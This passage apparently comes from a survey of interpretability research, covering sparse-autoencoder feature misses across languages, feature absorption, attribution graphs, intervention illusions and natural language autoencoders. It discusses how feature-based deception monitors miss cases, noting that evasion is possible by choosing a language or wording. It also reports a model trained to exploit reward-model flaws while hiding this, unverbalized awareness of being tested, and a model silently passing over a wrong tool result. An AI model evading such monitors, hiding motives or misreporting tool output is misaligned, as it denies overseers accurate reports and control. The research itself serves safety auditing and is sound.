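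Some of the misses also reflect faults in the label. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's top-activating examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian version. If the labelled concept is absent from a sentence, not firing on the Serbian version is not a failure to detect it. The feature responded to something in the English and Russian versions that the label does not mention.

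The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is the most reliable result because it avoids these problems. Neither script played a part in the selection, and both versions have the same words in the same order. The model does split Cyrillic into more tokens, about 2.3 per word compared with 2.0 for Latin. Karne found that, averaged over all layers, this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in the overlap between the two versions' feature sets. It therefore probably doesn't explain the extra misses in deep layers, although a direct test on the misses would be more convincing.

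A silent feature may also have come close to firing, because these SAEs set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. In layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop would have silenced it. The model may therefore represent the concept in Serbian Cyrillic, but more weakly, and a method without such a threshold might still detect it.

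### New texts that resemble the old ones

Features also miss texts in ordinary English. A feature's sensitivity is how often it fires on texts that contain a given concept. Huang and colleagues call this precision in their audit of GPT-2 XL. In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson measured the sensitivity of three Claude 3 Sonnet features that Anthropic had presented as examples earlier that year. The features' labels concerned brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

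Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 short passages and rated how relevant each concept was to them, from 0 to 10. On most passages rated 9 or 10, the corresponding feature did not fire on any token. The brain-science feature did not fire on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, and the tourism feature did not fire on one about Angkor Wat. The test covered every token, so these misses cannot be the result of checking only the last one.

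Other features often fired where these did not. One fired very close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science feature was inactive. The team concluded that several features may together represent a broad topic, and that a label for one of them should not imply that it covers the whole topic. They could not account for every clear instance of a concept, even by combining features they could interpret.

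When a feature does not activate on a text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the feature is unreliable. To test the feature separately from its label, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* used a language model to write new texts based only on excerpts that had activated the feature. Adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

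In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. In one of the largest dictionaries, about 2% of the features whose labels scored at least 0.9 still fired on at most a fifth of the new texts.

To check whether the generated texts were the problem, human judges did a blind comparison of some that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's original examples. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so the misses mostly come from the features. Some low scores may instead be due to a few generated texts that began with the crucial word, which left the model with no context before it.

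These averages probably make the features look better than they are, because the study left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and features that often failed to fire on their own examples when the surrounding text was shortened. The second rule alone excluded 51% of the features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. The remaining features are likely common ones that need little context.

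### Exceptions that another feature covers

Some misses occur because a more specific feature fires in place of the labelled one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because these are easy to check. One feature of Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words starting with S well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for variants of "short" fired instead.

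The "short" feature had absorbed part of the role of the more general "starts with S" feature. Its direction was only slightly similar to the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature usually did, so it added a similar amount of that direction. When the team turned off the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter of "short". This effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

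The preference for few active features explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model represents "sun" by s (ignoring its other properties) and "short" by s + t. An SAE could use either of two solutions:

| | Features that match the concepts | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "S" feature | s | s |
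| Direction of the "short" feature | t | s + t |
| "S" feature's activation on "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| "S" feature's activation on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "short" feature's activation on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both solutions reconstruct both words exactly, but absorption needs one active feature for "short" instead of two. Training that penalises total activation therefore favours absorption. If every direction must have length 1, the total under absorption is 1.41, still less than 2. The encoder can keep the "S" feature off for "short" by using the weights s − t, because (s − t)·(s + t) = 0 while (s − t)·s = 1.

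Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

To measure absorption in language models, the team tested words whose first letter a linear probe could identify from the model's activations. They counted a case as absorption if all the features for that letter were inactive and a single other feature with a related direction had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger dictionaries and when fewer features were active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives mean rates of up to about 0.35. The true rate is probably higher, because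 the count omits cases where several features produce the effect together or where the main feature is only weakly active.

First letters are an extreme case, because "short" always starts with S. Few semantic concepts have such strict subcategories, but the same logic applies wherever one concept nearly always implies another. If an SAE had one feature for deception and another for phishing emails, the deception feature might not activate on phishing emails, and its top-activating examples would not show this omission.

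Nobody has shown that absorption causes the Serbian misses. Karne suggests checking which features fire when the expected ones don't, because a more general feature might replace them when a text is in a less familiar form.

### Silence as evidence in monitoring

Misses matter most when someone uses a labelled feature as a monitor, for example by raising an alarm whenever a "deception" feature fires. Let p be the share of messages that are deceptive and m the feature's miss rate. If the feature never fires on honest messages, the chance that a message is deceptive even though the feature is silent is

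`p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)`

Suppose a deception monitor had the miss rates from layer 53. It would miss 73 of every 1,000 deceptive English paraphrases and 346 of every 1,000 deceptive messages in Serbian Cyrillic. If 1% of messages in each group were deceptive, the chance that an unflagged message was deceptive would be 0.07% for the English paraphrases and 0.35% for Serbian Cyrillic. Karne did not test a deception feature, so the real rates could be better or worse. They would probably be worse if people knew about the gap and chose a language or wording to avoid detection.

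Lowering the alarm's threshold would not catch these misses, because a feature that doesn't fire has an activation of exactly zero. The monitor's operator would have to measure its miss rate on known examples in every language and style it might encounter, and the label doesn't show which of these the feature misses.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested features as monitors for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including some with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A linear probe on the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even with new kinds of jailbreak. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training examples. The team had picked that feature for its performance, so choosing one by its label could hardly have done better. Probes that combined about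 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the probe on activations when tested on new jailbreaks.

The result covers one concept, and ordinary probes do not always transfer so well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied how models represent whether a question can be answered, and found that features that worked well within one dataset transferred unevenly to others. The performance of ordinary probes also varied widely.

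Smith and colleagues saw some promise in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes. Each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the extra features in the larger ones, so its general features should have fewer exceptions. These SAEs reduce absorption substantially, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found that their features, too, become less sensitive as the dictionary grows.

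A classifier that combines many features can work across languages. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier on all of an SAE's features to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. They tested it on requests translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier trained on the model's raw activations. But on requests written by people, the raw activations did slightly better in one of the comparisons. The SAE's training data also included extra biology text. The classifier learned each feature's weight from examples, so its success does not depend on any feature's label being right.

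## Named groups of features in circuit diagrams

A classifier can use an SAE's features unnamed, but an explanation in words needs names. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, combine many named features into a diagram of how a language model arrived at one answer. The diagram is a stronger claim than its labels are separately, because each name has to describe both when a group of features is active and how that group affects the next one.

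### How an attribution graph is built

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers begin by replacing the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, using only a few active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%. When a transcoder replaced the blocks in a smaller, 18-layer research model, the modified model predicted the same next token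 as the original on only 50% of test prompts.

The team therefore corrects the substitute for one prompt at a time. They add back whatever the transcoder missed, as fixed error terms. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier tokens, constant at the original model's values. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

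With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

`A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)`

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 2 to that feature's input. The target fires if the sum of its inputs is above its threshold.

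An algorithm then removes the features and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

People label a feature by hand, based on the texts on which it fires, the next tokens it makes more likely, and the features it connects to. They then manually merge features with related roles into supernodes, the named boxes in the published diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

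### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the diagram, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to Austin features, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut alongside two-step reasoning.

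Because the diagram describes the substitute, the team tested the diagram by intervening on the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. They also replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find a "California" group. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

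| Intervention | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals | These features help determine which state's capital the model gives | How much of the effect goes through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes | The model handles the state and the request for a capital largely separately | Whether the group does the same in other questions |
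| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives a completion that is not a capital | The name describes the group's effect on the output | Whether the group is active whenever the model names a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" | The answer can depend on an intermediate representation of the state | How much the answer depends on it when nobody intervenes |

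The swap is the best evidence because it should produce one particular wrong answer, Sacramento. Inhibiting a group could disrupt the model in various ways, many of which would stop it from saying "Austin". Sacramento is far from the most famous city in California, so the California features probably combined with the request for a capital rather than just making words about California more likely. Repeating the swap with a question about a state's largest city would test this directly.

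The drop in "Texas" when "Dallas" is inhibited is weaker evidence than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues explain that such experiments are almost bound to confirm direct connections, because the intervention acts through the same fixed weights used to calculate those connections in the graph. The informative results are those further along, such as the drop in "say Austin" and the change in the answer. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Some of that agreement probably arises because both measures depend on the same weights.

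Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for places other than US states, but these features needed stronger activation to change the answer. They call their case studies existence proofs and do not report how often swaps succeed across a large set of states. In a later replication by several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found a similar structure in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Texas features were active before "say Austin" features, and there were also shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

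Arora and colleagues looked for the same circuit in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They traced 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful automated labels. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's. The paper calls the match striking because the model and the type of component were both different, but the researchers already knew the six groups when they chose the 23 neurons. Some neurons also fit their group only loosely. One of the two in "Dallas" responds mainly to Houston, and one in "say Austin" has a label about words ending in "un".

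They then multiplied each group's activations by a number they chose between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their names, but scaling "state" did not change it. The most useful test used a single neuron from "say a capital" on 50 questions about different capitals. Multiplying its activation by values between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is better evidence for a label than one successful prompt, because the same neuron was tested on many questions and its activation stayed fairly close to normal.

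### Where hand grouping leaves room for a story

Researchers choose how to form a supernode based on what they want to show. They may group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar connections. A group's name can be reasonable for the prompt being studied but misleading as a general description of its features. A group about Michael Jordan, for example, includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name, and one of the Texas features fires on text about Texas law and government.

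Even a simple supernode name such as "say 'during'" may refer to different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them, and that features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A supernode can therefore keep its name from one prompt to the next while its members change, so a test on one prompt is weak evidence about the others.

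The researchers also set the strength of each intervention by trial and usually picked the range of layers with the largest effect. In a diagram of how the 18-layer model writes an acronym, inhibiting a "say _A" group at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, while −5 had a visible one. The group may have needed the greater strength because it had a single feature and influenced the answer only indirectly. But the freedom to try several strengths and layers makes a positive result more likely, whether or not the group's name is right.

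Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not rearrange the groups to fit the results. But they had no random baseline for the grouping. Someone could build one by forming groups at random from equally influential features, intervening on them at the same range of strengths, and counting how often the results seem to fit a plausible name. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes are and left readers to judge.

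Arithmetic features are among the few whose labels researchers can check thoroughly, because they can measure each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling these features from ordinary text. Judging by the number that came next in the examples, they had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for concepts such as refusal, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

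In the same case study, a plausible explanation for one intervention failed to predict the result of another. Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. They report both results and advise against reading much into the first.

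### Prompts the graphs cannot explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an estimate of how often the method was useful, not how often its interventions worked. The published case studies come from the successes.

Attention causes many of the failures. In one example, Haiku is asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, and correctly picks option B. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question, but does not explain why the model chose B over A or C. That choice depends on which option the model attends to, and the method takes the attention patterns as given.

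Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled in part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score depends on the token receiving information and the token that might supply it, and the team wrote the score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. For the question about the war, they found "correct answer" features on the right option that attracted attention. When they suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. The account is still incomplete, because it does not automatically show which features stopped the model from attending elsewhere.

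Error terms can also hide the important step. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even though a model may give a false answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features.

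### What a feature reads and what it writes

The mislabelled addition feature points to a more general problem. A label can be right about when a component fires but wrong about its effect, or the reverse. The Llama neuron in the "say a capital" group has an automated label about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. That label describes the neuron's input, while the group's name describes its effect. Both can be true here, but someone who wanted to change the model's answers would need the description of its effect.

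In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) based labels on a feature's effects on the model's output. One method compares the direction a feature adds to the model's activations with the weights that turn activations into next-token scores. This produces a list of the tokens the feature promotes most. Another amplifies the feature and records which tokens' probabilities change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a description from the list.

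One study tested labels in two ways, by checking whether text that fits the label activates the feature and whether the label matches text the model generates while the feature is amplified. Labels based on outputs described a feature's effect better than labels based on top-activating examples. Combining both kinds of information gave the best results on both tests. The output-based labels also helped find inputs that activated some features previously thought never to fire.

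Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispense with example texts and with the language model that writes labels. For each feature i, they compute two lists with one score for every token in the vocabulary:

`input scores = W_enc(i) × W_E`

`output scores = norm(W_dec(i)) × W_U`

W_enc(i) and W_dec(i) are the feature's encoder and decoder weights. W_E contains all the token embeddings, W_U converts activations to next-token scores, and norm is the rescaling the model usually applies before that conversion. High input scores suggest which tokens activate the feature, and high output scores suggest which tokens it promotes.

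A feature counts as semantic in this study if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Judged by output scores, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. The percentages depend on the cutoffs, and Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer. The rule can also exclude features for concepts that take several tokens or have very different spellings. The other three quarters of features may still have meaning, but a short list of tokens does not describe them well.

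In Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists pick out different features. Coherent input scores are common in early layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model, while coherent output scores become more common with depth and exceed 50% at the end. An output-based label for an early feature could therefore be poor even if the feature reliably responds to one word. Gemma 2 uses the same weights to embed tokens and to predict them, which helps explain why its two lists give similar results.

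Liu and Deng also switched features off on the prompts where those features fired most strongly. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. As with the direct connections in attribution graphs, some of this agreement is built in, especially in late layers, because the experiment removes the same direction used to calculate the output scores.

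Other features mainly affect where the model attends. Some make a token attend to tokens with any of a small set of other features, and some make many later tokens attend to the token they are active on. Removing a feature of the first kind typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature, and removing one of the second kind at least 9 times as much. This role would not be apparent from the texts on which such a feature fires or the words it promotes, and the original attribution graphs also omit it.

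### When an intervention creates the effect

Steering is good evidence that a component can influence an answer, but a label usually also implies that the component does so in ordinary use. The influence may be limited to one kind of text. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not generalize to web text. More seriously, an intervention can work by activating a part of the model that normally does nothing.

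Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied a form of interchange intervention that copies only one direction in a model's activations and leaves the rest unchanged. This can go wrong, for example, in a network with three neurons. Given an input x, neurons 1 and 3 both have activation x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so neuron 1 has no effect on it.

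Suppose a researcher thinks the average activation of neurons 1 and 2 represents x. They run the network on the input 1 and then on the input 3, and the average rises from 0.5 to 1.5. To copy this change into the first run, they add 1 to each neuron's activation.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, with the average from input 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

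Neuron 3 carries x to the output, but the intervention on this average gives exactly the output for 3, so it seems to confirm that the average carries x. Neuron 1 varies with x but affects nothing, and neuron 2 affects the output but never varies, so copying either alone would change nothing. The combined direction uses the variation in neuron 1 to activate a dormant pathway through neuron 2.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, including GPT-2 on sentences where it must name the person who receives something. They recommend removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeating the intervention. If the effect largely disappears, it probably depended on a dormant pathway. The danger is greatest with methods that search for the direction that changes the answer most, like the one they studied.

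In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even good explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and that the cases in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

A network that adds two numbers illustrates the first objection. Neuron 1 stores the first number and neuron 2 stores the second. The output is 4 for both the inputs 1 and 3 and the inputs 3 and 1. Copying neuron 1's value from the second run into the first changes the stored numbers to 3 and 3 and the output to 6, as expected if neuron 1 represents the first number.

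But neuron 1's direction is also a combination of two others, the sum of the neurons and the difference between them. Copying only the difference gives 3 and 1, so the output stays at 4. Copying only the sum also changes nothing, because both runs have the same sum. As in the three-neuron network, the two parts have an effect together but not separately. "The first number" is still clearly the right label for neuron 1, so the proposed check can reject a correct label.

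The two examples differ in the state that the intervention produces. In the adding network, the intervention produces activations of 3 and 3, which also occur whenever both inputs are 3. In the other network, it produces 2, 1 and 1, which no input could produce. Researchers can't list all the activations that occur normally in a large language model, but they can compare those produced by an intervention with the range they have observed.

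The Dallas experiment has an advantage here, because Anthropic trained the transcoder to reproduce the model's computation and did not search for directions that would change the answer to "Sacramento". But a transcoder feature never has a negative activation in normal use, and Ameisen and colleagues often activated new features well above their typical level. They suspect this was necessary because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. A useful check would be to set the California features to exactly their activations on the Oakland prompt and measure how much the probability of "Sacramento" rises, even if "Austin" remains the top answer.

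## Natural language autoencoders and false descriptions that score well

A label for a neuron, a feature or a supernode has to fit every text on which that component fires. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that has no fixed components. It takes an activation vector, the full list of numbers that one layer produces on one token, and describes it in a few short paragraphs of English. The description only has to fit that token in that text. However, training does not reward descriptions for being true, and many of them are false.

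### From numbers to English and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues start with two copies of the model they are studying, one as a verbalizer and the other as a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then predicts the vector from this description alone.

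An ordinary copy of the model has never received such a vector as input, so it responds with nonsense. The team therefore first trains both copies on guesses by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads a passage cut off at a random point and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write this guess when given the vector, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector when given the guess. Claude never sees the vector, so its guesses are summaries of the passage.

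Reinforcement learning follows. The closer the reconstructor gets to the original vector, the higher the verbalizer's reward, and the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style of writing. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

`FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (mean squared error of always guessing the average vector)`

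An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average vector. Training on Claude's guesses gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs without Claude's guesses, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The team therefore paraphrased the final descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French to check for a hidden code. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information is mostly in what the descriptions mean. The test doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description would also keep its meaning when paraphrased.

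### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had a prompt that someone had translated into English and a response left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. This is good evidence for the descriptions, because the search could easily have found nothing.

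In another case, Opus used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph was consistent with this, with features for "ends with 91" active before the tool returned its result.

The team also edited descriptions to test whether they reflect something the model uses. In one experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random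 vector. The team takes this as evidence of a belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited state affects the choice, but point out that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

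An important use of the method is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any token's description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that they flagged 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and less than 1% of real conversations. The rates rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

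The real conversations provide a baseline, which many labelling studies lack. But flagging a transcript when the verbalizer mentions a test on just one of 50 tokens magnifies small errors. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test on one token in a thousand, the rule would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. The team flagged 4% of its ordinary coding sessions, and it recommends using the rates only for comparisons. Šekrst and Geld add that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the same changes, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

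The researchers also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor without access to the training data uncovered the motive in 12 to 15% of runs when it could read the descriptions, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools.

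Ten days after the release, Neuronpedia began using verbalizers to label SAE features. In a post also called *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe giving the verbalizer a feature's direction instead of an activation vector. Some of the labels matched the feature's top-activating examples, but Lin and Chanin call the approach "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it sometimes works. The verbalizer has learned to describe only whole activation vectors, which combine many features.

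They also introduced three ways to score existing labels with these models. One passes the label through the reconstructor and compares the result with the feature's direction, which almost always gives a very low score. The other two compare the label's text embedding with that of a description from the verbalizer, using either the whole description or only its last paragraph. These two worked better, but they measure whether two machine-written texts agree, and both texts could be wrong. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* also used descriptions from a verbalizer, and they led to no better labels.

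### How many of the claims are true

To measure accuracy, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activation vectors into separate claims and check each one against the text. It classified 64% of claims about themes as true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description correctly mentioned the Joseon dynasty but also named a source that was not in the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

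The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld suggest this is because the reconstructor benefits from anything that points to the right region of activation space, whether or not it is true. This fits the finding that deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one.

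A hypothetical example shows how a false description could score well. The description says that a state occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model has decided to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to reconstruct the vector. If so, replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score. Nobody has measured how often this happens, because the accuracy figures cover only claims about the text, which an auditor can check by reading it.

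### Training on deliberately false guesses

In August 2026, researchers used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into its guesses. Carthage still appeared in 9% of the descriptions after 100 steps, but in 0.6% after 200. This is probably because descriptions have a length limit, and a remark that is the same for every vector takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

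For the main experiment, Claude wrote guesses that were false but related to the passage. For a passage about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged what share of the claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
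| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended up with almost the same FVE, although more than 99% of the claims in one of them were implausible. Reinforcement learning made that version slightly more truthful and the normal version much less truthful.

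The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true statements are enough for a good reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when told to make everything up, and the final paragraph of a description is usually about that word. When they trained another version using only the last paragraph of each guess, it still reached an FVE of 0.67.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If the verbalizer mentioned Portuguese fishing villages whenever a passage was about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn the association and recover the right vector, even though the description would mislead a person. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

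Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that this kind of failure is always possible. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ a rule that swaps texts one for one, for example by exchanging "cat" and "dog" everywhere. If the verbalizer's output goes through σ, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading, the whole process is

`R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))`

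where h is the activation vector. The reconstruction is exactly the same as before, but every description of a cat now says "dog". No FVE, however high, can therefore guarantee that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean. The proof leaves open whether descriptions with a higher FVE tend to be more truthful in practice.

The August results come from one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and from 20,000 training documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration for that model. The descriptions for Opus 4.6 appear far more accurate, even though their FVE was only 0.61. The two studies used different judges and ways of counting, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the judging alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Larger models may therefore produce better descriptions. Repeating the experiment with false guesses on a model the size of Opus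 would show whether its accuracy also depends on a truthful start, but nobody has reported doing this.

### Rewarding correct names

An experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B in July 2026 tried to correct the false details directly. About 90% of the specific claims in the original descriptions, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the text. Yet replacing these claims with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, whereas rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. A wrong name can evidently help the reconstructor, as the Portuguese fishing villages could.

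The researcher then added a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appeared in the text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% while the FVE stayed at about 0.42, so the false names were not necessary for the reconstruction. But the reward checks only whether a name appears in the text, so "Mike is alive" counts as correct even if the text says that Mike has died. It also doesn't test claims about the model's reasoning, because no text can confirm them.

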